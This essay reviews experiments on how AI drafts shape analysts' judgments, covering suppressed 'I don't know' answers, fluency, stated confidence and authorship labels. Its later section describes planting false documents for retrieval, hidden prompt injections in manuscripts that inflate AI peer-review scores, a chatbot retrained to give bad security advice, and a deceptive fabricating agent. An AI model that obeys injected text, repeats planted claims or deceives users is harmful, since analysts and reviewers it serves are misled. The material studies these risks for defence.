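An analyst can accept the draft's answer, choose a rival one, or report that the evidence is insufficient for a judgment. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how willing people are to take the last option when a machine answer is available.

In five experiments, 3,132 people recruited online tried to answer six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could decline to answer any question. Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that seldom appear in online text, and the model got them wrong almost every time. From the second experiment on, participants saw recorded wrong answers from the same model. The table gives the percentage of questions that people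 declined to answer.

| Experiment | Participants | How the AI's answer appeared | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | Recorded, on request | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | Recorded, on request | 17 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | 843 | Recorded, on request | 32 | 2 | 41 | 8 |
| 4 | 853 | Recorded, shown automatically | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |

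People who could ask the AI almost stopped declining to answer. Pooled across the experiments without payment, they answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, about a third of the 27.5% for people without the AI. Only one experiment measured confidence. Among its unpaid participants, confidence was about two and a half times as high with the AI as without it (75.9 against 29.6 on a scale of 0 to 100). The phrase "nearly doubled" in the paper's abstract fits the paid groups (73.5 against 37.7).

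Unlike Anthropic's trial, these experiments have right answers and an unaided group, so they allow the full comparison. In the third experiment, people without AI or payment got 28% right, declined 32% and got 40% wrong. People with AI got 11% right, declined 2% and got 87% wrong. The wrong advice therefore raised the error rate by 47 points. Some of that increase came from people who would otherwise have declined, but the drop in correct answers means that others could have answered correctly without the AI.

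Marcoccia and colleagues paid some groups ten cents for a right answer, deducted ten cents for a wrong one and left the total unchanged for "I don't know". They had expected payment to make people decline more often and AI to weaken that effect, but AI did not weaken it. Payment made people ask the AI somewhat less (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and improved their accuracy, but people with AI still declined far less often than people without it. Based on that experiment's averages, a person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, compared with nothing for declining every question.

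Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the sharp drop in how often participants declined to answer cannot count as sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That holds only for someone who knew the model was bad at this, and the participants had no way of knowing. Some leading models that the researchers checked were often right on five of the six questions, so trusting a model on film trivia was a reasonable guess, though a wrong one. It remains untested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually right, which is closer to what an intelligence agency would provide.

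The parallel with analysis also needs care, because "the reporting does not support a judgment" is a finding about the evidence, rather than an admission of ignorance like "I don't know" about a turtle. That finding can lead an agency to collect more, and it differs from "roughly even chance", which is an estimate. But an analyst would reach it the same way, by noticing that the available information doesn't answer the question, and a draft makes this harder to notice because it supplies an answer. The two trick questions in the Munich exercise posed a version of this problem. A drafting tool could at least be built to offer "insufficient evidence" as a conclusion, though it is unclear whether analysts would accept that as readily as an estimate.

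### Poor advice that still helped

Forecasting is the laboratory task closest to writing a key judgment, because forecasters must assign a probability to a future event and researchers can score them once the outcome is known. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language model throughout. One group's assistant was instructed to give high-quality advice like that of "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record at prediction. Another group's assistant was deliberately made overconfident and prone to neglect base rates, or how often such events usually happen. In the missile case, such an assistant might focus on the covered launch pad and ignore how rarely covered pads have led to launches.

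People using either of the stronger assistants forecast 24–28% more accurately than the control group, which had a less advanced model that offered no numerical predictions. One question distorted the results. Without it, the gains were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the poor one.

The experiment cannot show that people see through bad advice. Nobody forecast entirely without AI, so the gain is relative to forecasting with a weaker model. The poor assistant was still a capable system with bad habits, and its advice may have been better than what most volunteers would have thought of alone, so a person could have improved by copying it every time. The 12-point difference between the two gains is a rough measure of how much the bad habits hurt, and it depends on a decision to drop one of six questions after the fact.

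In an older experiment, the same tool helped management consultants on some tasks and hurt their performance on another. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his colleagues had consultants do realistic tasks with or without a GPT model. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better results. On one task the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than those without it.

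MIT Sloan reports that even highly skilled workers could not easily tell which tasks the models could do well. The models have improved a great deal since, and the particular task in that study may be easy for them now. But it is still hard to know which tasks they do well, and for an analyst the answer may differ between two questions about the same country. A model might estimate well whether a government will hold an election on time, because there are plenty of past cases, and estimate badly whether its leader is bluffing.

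### Committing to an answer first

If the first figure on the page has this much influence, the analyst could supply it. Mediafax reports that one proposal from Anthropic's trial is an agent that asks for the specialist's opinion before giving its own. KIberblick advises people to note which way they lean before writing a prompt.

The trial gives some indication of how much committing to a judgment first might help. Among participants who had already taken a side, the agent's lean changed the outcome by 53 points, compared with 72 points across all decisions, so about three-quarters of the effect remained. Even this modest protection may be an overestimate, because the researchers did not assign anyone to commit first, and people who volunteered an opinion probably held it more firmly than people required to record one would. The sample is also small. If participants spoke first in the remaining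 23% of some 200 decisions and the agent opposed them in half of those, the 60% switching rate comes from about two dozen cases.

However, these participants had only stated a preference while working with the agent. Analysts might stick more firmly to a written estimate with reasons that a supervisor could read later. A proper test would randomly assign analysts to write such an estimate first or go straight to the draft, and would include drafts that deserve rejection.

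Those bad drafts are essential, because standing firm is useful only when the draft is worse than the analyst. For a question with two possible answers, suppose the analyst's first view and the draft are right or wrong independently of each other. If *q* is the chance that the analyst is right, *r* the chance that the draft is right and *s* the chance that the analyst switches when the two disagree, then

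final accuracy = (1 − s) × q + s × r

Take an analyst who is right 60% of the time.

| Chance of switching when the draft disagrees | Final accuracy if the draft is right 80% of the time | Final accuracy if the draft is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 72% | 42% |
| 90% | 78% | 33% |

Going from 90% to 60% raises accuracy by nine points with the bad draft and lowers it by six with the good one. By this arithmetic, commitment protects analysts against bad drafts but makes them slightly less accurate in normal times. It does more than that only if writing down their reasons makes people better at telling good drafts from bad, so that they switch mainly when they should. The formula assumes that people cannot tell the difference. Anthropic's trial could not test this because no option was wrong.

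*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports the opposite of automation bias, in which people wrongly reject an AI's judgment. An analyst who has already signed an estimate has one more motive to reject an AI judgment that contradicts it.

A form that requires a probability before showing the draft might also encourage analysts to guess, and the guess would then become their anchor. In the film experiment that asked people how confident they were after every question, the group without AI declined to answer only 17% of the time, compared with 36% and 44% in the two earlier experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the confidence question had encouraged guessing, and when they removed it from the next experiment, the rate rose to 32%. Other differences between the experiments could have contributed. The form should accept "insufficient evidence" as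 a first answer.

Agencies want drafts because they save time, but recording an estimate before seeing the draft also takes time. A considered estimate requires the analyst to read a good part of the reporting, which uses up much of the time the tool saved. However, an agency that keeps these first estimates can use them to calculate the weight of advice for its own staff. A quicker estimate probably gives less protection against automation bias. Someone who has read two of forty reports can write down a number in a minute, but will have little reason to defend it against a draft based on all forty.

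## How fluent wording, length and stated confidence change belief

An analyst who cannot check a draft judgment against anything else has to rely partly on how it reads. Language-model text usually reads well whether or not it is right, and it often comes with a long explanation, a statement of confidence or a label naming its author. Any of these can change how strongly people believe the same claim.

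### What a test of fluency would need

People tend to take fluency, or ease of reading, as a sign of truth, so a statement seems more believable if it is smoothly worded, clearly printed or familiar. This is somewhat reasonable with human authors, because someone who writes clearly about a missile range probably knows something about it, but less so with a language model, which writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

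To show that smooth wording causes acceptance, a researcher has to change only the wording and keep the claims, caveats, length, layout, stated confidence and author's name the same. For the missile case, the test sentences might look like this.

| | Matches the reporting | False |
|---|---|---|
| Rough | "Fuel, so heard a cousin, has come at the range." | "Fuel, so confirm photographs, has come at the range." |
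| Smooth | "A cousin heard that fuel has arrived at the range." | "Photographs confirm that fuel has arrived at the range." |

If readers accept the false claim more often in its smooth form, that shows an effect of wording only if both versions make the same claim, and polishing tends to change the claim. "Fuel has arrived" reads better than the cousin's story partly because it omits the cousin, so a reader who prefers it may be responding to a firmer claim rather than better prose.

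*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), a study of research summaries, comes fairly close to this test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produced two new abstracts for each of 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release, one by editing the original abstract and the other by writing from the full paper. The 69 readers, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate, rated the edited abstracts best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones worst.

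The same model wrote both versions under the same style guidelines, so both were presumably fluent, and fluency alone cannot explain the ratings. Editing may have worked best because it improved the wording of points the authors had already chosen well. But the model also had instructions to write 150 to 200 words and may have dropped caveats to fit, so length and content varied along with wording.

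### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans, recruited online, to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, which are all old models now. In one experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, and in another, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded.

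People thought an answer from GPT-3.5 was more likely to be right when the text that came with it was longer. The long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had a median of 34, and the briefest version was a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is A."

Long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the bare sentence, compared with 50% for guessing. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. However, longer explanations usually contain more reasons too, and the experiment does not separate the effect of length from the effect of the added reasons.

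An agency that tells its drafting tool to justify every judgment more fully could therefore make the wrong judgments more convincing too, much as model explanations hid errors in the data-extraction experiment. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound surer than they should. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable text to follow may be text that supports it.

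### Wording that matches the model's own confidence

The probability a language model assigns to its answer is often a better guide to whether the answer may be wrong than the model's wording is. Researchers can read out this probability on multiple-choice questions, and Steyvers and colleagues call it model confidence. In an illustration in their paper, the model assigns its answer a probability of 46%, while a reader who sees only the explanation estimates 95%.

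They compared the two kinds of confidence in two ways. Calibration error measures how far confidence is from actual accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |average confidence in group − share correct in group|

Each group covers a band of confidence, such as 80–100%. If readers' confidence in a group of answers averages 90% but only 60% of those answers are right, the group adds 30 points to the calibration error, weighted by its size. Discrimination is the chance that readers rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

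| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points, lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Readers, wording matched to model confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination (guessing = 50%)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
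| Readers, wording matched to model confidence | 69% | 65% | 69% |

Readers given a language model's ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They did better when the explanation opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" to match the model's own confidence.

Nobody used a system that matched its wording to the model's confidence. The researchers gave each answer a level of certainty regardless of the model's confidence, then kept only the ratings where the two matched. The UC Irvine press release (2025) obscures this by describing the wording as linked to the model's confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to get the best results from the same data, which slightly inflates the figures. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was about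 65%, still better than 59%.

An intelligence agency would want to know whether wording such as "I am not sure" makes people accept fewer wrong statements without rejecting more right ones. The phrase lowers belief in whatever answer follows it, so it helps only to the extent that the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a digest contains 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and the tool marks 12 of the false claims and 16 of the true ones as unsure, a discrimination (AUC) of 0.70. An analyst who rejects every marked claim accepts 40% of the false claims and loses 20% of the true ones. An analyst who checks the 28 marked claims against the original reports finds 12 errors and loses no true claims, for about a quarter of the work of checking everything. In both cases, eight false claims get through unmarked, and they may look safer than before because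 other claims carry a warning.

The participants could not do that kind of checking. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matched wording did not improve their accuracy, because knowing that an answer is doubtful is not enough to identify the right one. Analysts could gain more from the same warning because they can go back to the reports, but the experiment did not test this.

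Telling a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity just after they collide and stick together. When the researchers then asked it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a muddled argument that ended in a different, wrong answer. An instruction to "express uncertainty" could therefore introduce new errors into a draft, so it is safer to add the warning outside the text.

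### A percentage beside the answer

A tool could instead state its confidence as a number. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They recruited 1,364 people and analysed the 1,161 who used the confidence scale consistently. Participants answered ten yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimated how likely they were to be right, and the payments rewarded honest estimates. They could then revise each answer. One group revised without help, another saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw both the model's answer and its stated confidence.

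| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model answer (396 people) | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% | 4.0 points |
| Model's answer (386) | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 8.7 points |
| Model's answer and confidence (379) | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% | 14.6 points |

Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. The model's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy did. Adding the model's stated confidence did not significantly improve accuracy further, but it significantly increased overconfidence.

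The displayed confidence numbers were much too high. On a set of 2,000 questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 94%, but it was right 68% of the time. Higher numbers still indicated more reliable answers. When the model stated more than 90%, it was right nearly four times out of five, and when it stated 90% or less, it was right about half the time. A reader who saw "85%" had no way to know this. In Directive 203's terms, 85% means "very likely", but these answers deserved "roughly even chance".

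People who saw the less confident answers became no more accurate, but their overconfidence grew by 13 points if they saw only the answer and by 16 points if they also saw its stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence above 90% were better founded and raised accuracy by about 10 to 13 points.

The results of Sun and colleagues and of Steyvers and colleagues are therefore compatible. Readers respond to expressions of confidence, which helps them when answers marked "not sure" are often wrong but hurts them when even doubtful answers come with high percentages. An agency could correct misleading percentages by testing its model on questions with known answers and showing how often the model was right at each level of stated confidence. That would work only if new questions resembled the test questions, and intelligence agencies often want answers about situations that have not come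 up before.

Over the ten rounds, people who saw both the answer and the confidence began giving their own first answers faster than the other groups, although the groups did not differ in the first round. They may have put less thought into a first answer because they knew help was coming. If analysts do the same, by the twentieth report they may be putting little thought into the estimates they record before seeing a draft.

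### Labels for human and machine authors

An agency could also label model text and leave readers to adjust. In the experiment on crash summaries, labeling the author as an AI made little difference to what people remembered. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested labels on a task closer to reviewing a colleague's argument. They asked 505 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how logical 32 comments on news stories were. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, a flaw in reasoning that a reader can spot without outside knowledge. One of these argued that because fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition.

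The researchers showed everyone the same comments but varied the label. People rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average with no label, 2.53 with the label "AI" and 2.59 with "AI with human assistance". The averages were much higher with the labels "human" (3.35) and "human with AI assistance" (3.37). Sound comments averaged about 3.8 whatever the label, so the label mattered only when the reasoning was poor.

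So a human label made people less wary, but an AI label did not make them warier than people who saw no label. A label effect of nearly one point on a five-point scale is very large, and another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on that figure. People in the two human-led groups also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits the idea that they read less critically.

For an agency, the most important result is how participants interpreted the mixed labels. They took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas that a person had refined. If a model drafts a key judgment and an analyst edits it, the second label is accurate. But the finished report will carry the analyst's or the agency's name, and an acknowledgement of AI would probably read like the first label. Readers may then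 give a machine's weak reasoning the benefit of the doubt they give to colleagues. The same could happen in a shift handover.

Readers cannot be relied on to recognise machine text that has no label. The machine-learning readers in the study of abstracts could not reliably tell human from model writing, although they were confident in their guesses. They still tended to give higher ratings to abstracts they thought a person had written. Akpinar and colleagues also found that some readers wanted AI use disclosed, some were sceptical but pragmatic, and others were optimistic, so the same label may affect readers differently.

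### After a visible error

People sometimes react to machine text with lasting distrust. In a study from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025), 68 people read a model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer contained an error. After each answer, participants rated their trust in the model and the answer's reliability.

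Trust dropped as soon as the error appeared, and it recovered far more slowly than ratings of reliability did. Some participants still expressed distrust after the model was answering correctly again. The researchers tried three remedies: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, and a way for users to give feedback and control it. Trust recovered at the same rate with all three. Every participant received a remedy, so the experiment cannot show whether any of them helped.

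This result seems to conflict with the experiment on emissions figures, in which three wrong suggestions at the start did not make workers more careful. One explanation is that trust can fall only if people notice the mistake. Another is that trust ratings may not predict behaviour. Skitka's students underestimated their automated aid's accuracy, yet many still followed its wrong instructions. Martell and colleagues measured opinions of the model, so their results do not show whether people who distrusted it would have accepted fewer wrong answers.

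Analysts could show both reactions at once. An analyst might abandon a useful function after an obvious error, as the Munich soldiers gave up on the faulty tags, and keep relying on another whose errors are harder to see. The early weeks with a new tool would then matter a great deal, as the researchers argue, but analysts would learn mostly about obvious errors during that time.

### Stating uncertainty in intelligence reports

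British officials considered how to word uncertainty before most of these experiments. In 2023 the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the government's senior decision-makers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) examined how to tell decision-makers about the limits of "AI-enriched" intelligence, meaning findings based wholly or partly on machine learning. They used interviews and focus groups with 30 people and an exercise with 16 senior officials.

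Hughes and colleagues recommended standard terms for AI-related limits. They also proposed that analysts combine just two technical measures of a model, its accuracy and its consistency over time, into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would feed into the probability terms and confidence statements that British assessments already use. Most of the people they consulted thought the final report usually needed to state only that AI had played a part.

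A single rating for a whole report is easy to read, but it would do little to help anyone find an error. The gains in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues came from wording that varied from answer to answer. If every sentence has the same rating because the same model produced them all, the rating gives a reader no reason to doubt one sentence more than another. It could help an official decide how much weight to give the report, but the analyst writing it needs warnings about individual sentences.

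The exercise offers some evidence against a general tendency to defer to AI. The officials scrutinised the AI findings much more closely than they would normally scrutinise other sources, and they wanted corroboration from intelligence that people could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. However, they were discussing invented output from a classification system in an election-security scenario, and they knew that it came from AI and that researchers were watching. The study did not test whether they would accept false statements in a fluent summary, particularly one not labelled as AI-generated.

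One interviewee warned that detailed information about an AI tool could lead decision-makers to give the tool more weight and discard other sources. This worry is reasonable, since the added number in Sun and colleagues' experiment raised confidence without significantly improving accuracy.

Intelligence analysts may also differ from the online volunteers in how they read expressions of uncertainty. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes an experiment by Dhami, Witt and de Werd that compared verbal and visual presentations of probability in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to the verbal expressions, but they were inconsistent with every format. If the same analyst reads "likely" differently from one report to the next, even well-matched wording will be less useful.

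Dreslin and Baweja, who also worked on the trust experiment, concluded that it was still unclear how analysts use uncertainty information from models. In July 2025 they had proposed, but not begun, interviews in which they would show analysts at four US national laboratories model outputs with different expressions of uncertainty. Interviews could show which formats analysts understand and prefer, but people may prefer a format that makes them too confident. Testing for this would require the controlled experiment that the researchers list as future work, and it would need to include wrong outputs.

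## Planted content and red-team exercises

Researchers who test readers with wrong outputs usually write the errors themselves, as they did with the chatbot that stuck to its false claims about sneezing. An adversary trying to mislead an intelligence agency would more likely leave the model alone and put false material where it looks for sources, for example on a fake local news site. Planted content therefore tests the search, the model and the reader together, while seeded errors test only the reader. It also weakens the reader's most obvious defence, opening the source.

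### When the source agrees with the error

Suppose the fake site reports that fuel has reached the missile range, and a model condenses the story faithfully.

| | Seeded error | Planted content |
|---|---|---|
| Where the false statement starts | In the machine's summary | In a source document |
| What the analyst finds on opening the source | A contradiction | The same claim |
| What could expose it | Comparing the summary with the source | Doubting the source, or finding independent evidence |

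An analyst who conscientiously opens the article will come away more confident. The rule for when a check is worth the effort depends on the chance that the check will reveal the error, and here that chance is close to zero.

Analysts have long been trained to ask who a source is and what it gains by lying, but a summary can remove the information they need to answer. For example, "Local media report that fuel has arrived" omits the site's name and the fact that the site appeared last month.

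Rates from seeded-error experiments could therefore be too low for planted content, because participants with a true source in front of them could catch the mistake. The rates could also be too high for a specialist who knows which of a country's news sites are real.

### From document to judgment

For planted content to mislead an analyst through a model, the search has to fetch it, the model has to repeat it and the analyst has to accept it:

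P(planted claim accepted) = P(document retrieved) × P(model repeats it | retrieved) × P(analyst accepts it | repeated)

In an invented example, the search retrieves a planted story 30% of the time, the model repeats the story in 60% of those cases, and the analyst accepts it in half of the cases where the model repeats it. The analyst therefore accepts the planted story 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9%, of the time. Halving any one of the three rates halves the result, so an agency might gain as much from a better filter on its document collection as from training its analysts.

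An adversary can compensate for a low success rate by planting more stories. If ten planted stories each had an independent 9% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%.

The formula leaves out planted stories that analysts find without the tool. If an unaided analyst would read one story in ten and believe 40% of the planted ones they read, the unaided rate would be 4%, and the tool would account for only 5 of the 9 percentage points. A good tool could lower the risk, since it can compare a story with hundreds of others that nobody has time to read.

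An exercise that scored any mention of a planted claim as a success for the adversary would exaggerate the danger. A model that writes "one unverified site claims that fuel has arrived" has passed the claim on without endorsing it, and an analyst who keeps that wording has not made an error.

A seeded-error experiment puts the error directly into the model's output and measures how often people accept it. Most research on planted documents measures how often the model repeats the planted claim, and sometimes how often the document reaches the model. Multiplying rates from separate experiments would give a misleading estimate of how often people accept planted claims, because the claims that get past a model are probably the more plausible ones, and people may accept those more readily than errors a researcher made up.

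### One report that looks like three

Intelligence services have long had trouble with circular reporting, in which a claim passes through several organisations and comes back looking like independent confirmation. For example, one service passes a rumour to a second, the second includes it in an assessment, and the first reads the assessment as support for the rumour.

Language models can produce the same effect within one office. If the fake fuel story feeds a morning digest, a summary of the week's reporting on the range and a colleague's draft, and none of them names the original article, an analyst may count them as three sources, which is false corroboration.

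To see how much damage planted content can do, suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that fuel has arrived at 25%, and thinks a report of its arrival is three times as likely to appear if it has arrived as if it hasn't. Each independent report then triples the odds.

| Reports the analyst counts | Chance that fuel has arrived | Directive 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | unlikely |
| One | 50% | roughly even chance |
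| Two | 75% | likely |
| Three | 90% | very likely |

The analyst's only mistake is counting one story three times, which raises the estimate from "roughly even chance" to "very likely". The correct estimate is 25%, because the adversary would have published the story whether or not any fuel had arrived.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulation with one fabricating AI agent among five honest ones. The honest agents could pick up claims through conversation, their own stored memory and web search. The researchers invented 540 false claims, ranging from highly plausible to impossible, and checked that none of the 1,618 background pages on the simulated web mentioned the made-up people and things in them. Any page about them that an honest agent later found therefore traced back to the fabricator. The agents accepted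 claims at similar rates under different search methods, so changing the search engine may not help much. All six participants were models, so the experiment did not measure whether a person would mistake such pages for independent sources.

A drafting tool could help by showing how many original documents a claim comes from, instead of how many summaries mention it. That would reveal when three summaries repeat the same document, but an adversary could respond by publishing the story on three sites.

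Records of this kind would also be useful after someone exposes the fake site. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) argues that agencies need to know which products an AI system has influenced, so that they can work out which judgments to reopen if it proves unreliable. She points out that a company can patch its model but cannot recall an intelligence estimate. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, is mainly concerned with models that misuse their access, but the same records would help with planted documents.

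### How often models repeat planted documents

Shah and Ozgur (2026) report the clearest figures in *Synthetic Web*. They generated four artificial internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, then asked six models 587 questions, ten times each, with ordinary search results and again with one false article at the top of the first search. With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3, o1 and GPT-4o had similar drops.

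GPT-5 therefore lost about 72% of its right answers (46.9 of 65.1 points). This is not quite the rate at which it repeated the planted claim, since some of the new wrong answers may have been wrong in another way. The experiment also forced the false article into first place, whereas a real adversary would have to get it there. All six models are now at least a generation old.

The models had access to enough evidence to reject the planted claims. Several independent articles supported each true claim, while the planted claim typically appeared in only one, and the models could make up to 100 rounds of searches and readings. But they rarely searched further when the evidence conflicted, and they remained highly confident when they were wrong, so a warning system based on their stated confidence would have missed many of these errors.

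"Deep research" agents, which search many sources and write a long report, fail in similar ways. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a single plausible document often led agents to a false conclusion on tasks they had previously solved correctly, even though they could still have worked out the right answer from the available records. The researchers conclude that agents need to check direct claims against the underlying records. In the missile case, an agent would need to notice that shipping records show no fuel delivery when an article says outright that fuel has arrived.

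*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of open-source software and model, and one commercial system. Models had consistently classified the planted material as misleading when asked to verify it, but research agents could still adopt its conclusions in their reports. Telling the agents to verify evidence and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim each reduced the problem, but using both did not eliminate it. No people judged the reports, so the study did not measure their effect on human judgment.

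The first link is easier to defend in a large collection. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested documents written to mislead a retrieval system and found that they reached the top ten results less often as the collection grew, because they had more competition. Ten annotators with experience in language-technology research also rated how suspicious 600 documents looked. They flagged 14.7% of the study's own planted documents, compared with 56.7% and 83.3% of those made by two older methods, whose text read less naturally.

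Agencies could use human screeners in this way to vet open-source material before it reaches a model. At these rates, the screeners would stop most clumsy fakes but miss about six in seven of the fluent ones. The annotators judged only the documents, not answers based on them, so the 14.7% doesn't measure how often a reader would catch a planted claim in a summary.

Planted text can also contain instructions for the model instead of false facts. Some scientists have hidden such text in manuscripts to get favourable reviews from reviewers who use AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites evidence that injected text can raise a model's review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. This is a real case of people targeting a tool that professionals use to read documents, but the figures measure only the model's scores, not how many human reviewers passed them on.

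### A chatbot altered to give bad advice

A few experiments have deliberately shown people deceptive output. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with the help of a security chatbot. The participants knew Windows but were not security professionals, and they believed they were testing the chatbot's usefulness. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

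Eight participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. If "some" means one task out of two, participants followed bad advice in 20 of 30 tasks, an over-reliance rate of about 67%. With only 15 participants, the share of people who would follow at least some bad advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

Lit and colleagues classified participants as distrusting the altered chatbot in 17 of 28 cases, compared with 8 of 42 for the unaltered one. Some who distrusted the altered chatbot followed its instructions anyway. One participant with no firewall experience carried them out with "little confidence in their correctness".

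The participants had no internet access, and the task instructions told them to ask the chatbot, so anyone who rejected its advice had to guess. An analyst in a secure building at least has other reporting. The study also had no group working without a chatbot, and some people would have chosen a weak password unaided. The researchers altered the model through extra training and did not plant documents for it to find, so the 67% applies only to the third link.

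### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

A much larger experiment tested how people respond to AI-generated arguments for false claims. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) recruited 589 Americans online to rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. One group saw only a true-or-false verdict, and the other also saw a reason, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

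On false headlines, a deceptive verdict alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32. On true headlines, the researchers report that the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. A draft judgment with no reasoning attached could therefore still move readers considerably.

Every headline came with feedback, so the comparison is probably with honest feedback. If so, the figures combine the harm of a false verdict with the benefit of a true one, as in the experiment on crash summaries. They also measure how far beliefs moved, so they are not an over-reliance rate. A person who went from 1.5 to 2.5 on a false headline moved a full point but still thought it was probably false.

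Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.29 to 0.40 points more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison in advance. They suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people who already rated a headline roughly correctly had much more room to move away from the truth than towards it.

Two sample sizes appear in reports of this work. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings because it includes a second group that judged trivia. The published paper analyses only the headlines, with 589 people and 11,780 ratings, although one sentence in it still gives 23,840 ratings. Leaving out the trivia is no great loss, because one printed example treats "The black box in a plane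 is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that flight recorders are bright orange, as deceptive.

Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not support the verdict than when it did, which roughly cancelled the belief an explanation added. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. That would help against weak reasoning but not much against planted content, which supplies a false premise and can leave the logic intact. For example, "Fuel has arrived, and launches have usually followed fuel, so a test is likely" is a reasonable argument if fuel has in fact arrived.

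People were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline with a deceptive explanation if they rated themselves as more knowledgeable about it. They rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel informed.

### Trust in explanations for wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found a more useful role for knowledge. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong, with explanations designed to persuade. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose their main reason for the rating.

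| Main reason for the trust rating | Share of wrong-answer trials | Trust when the answer was wrong | Trust when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

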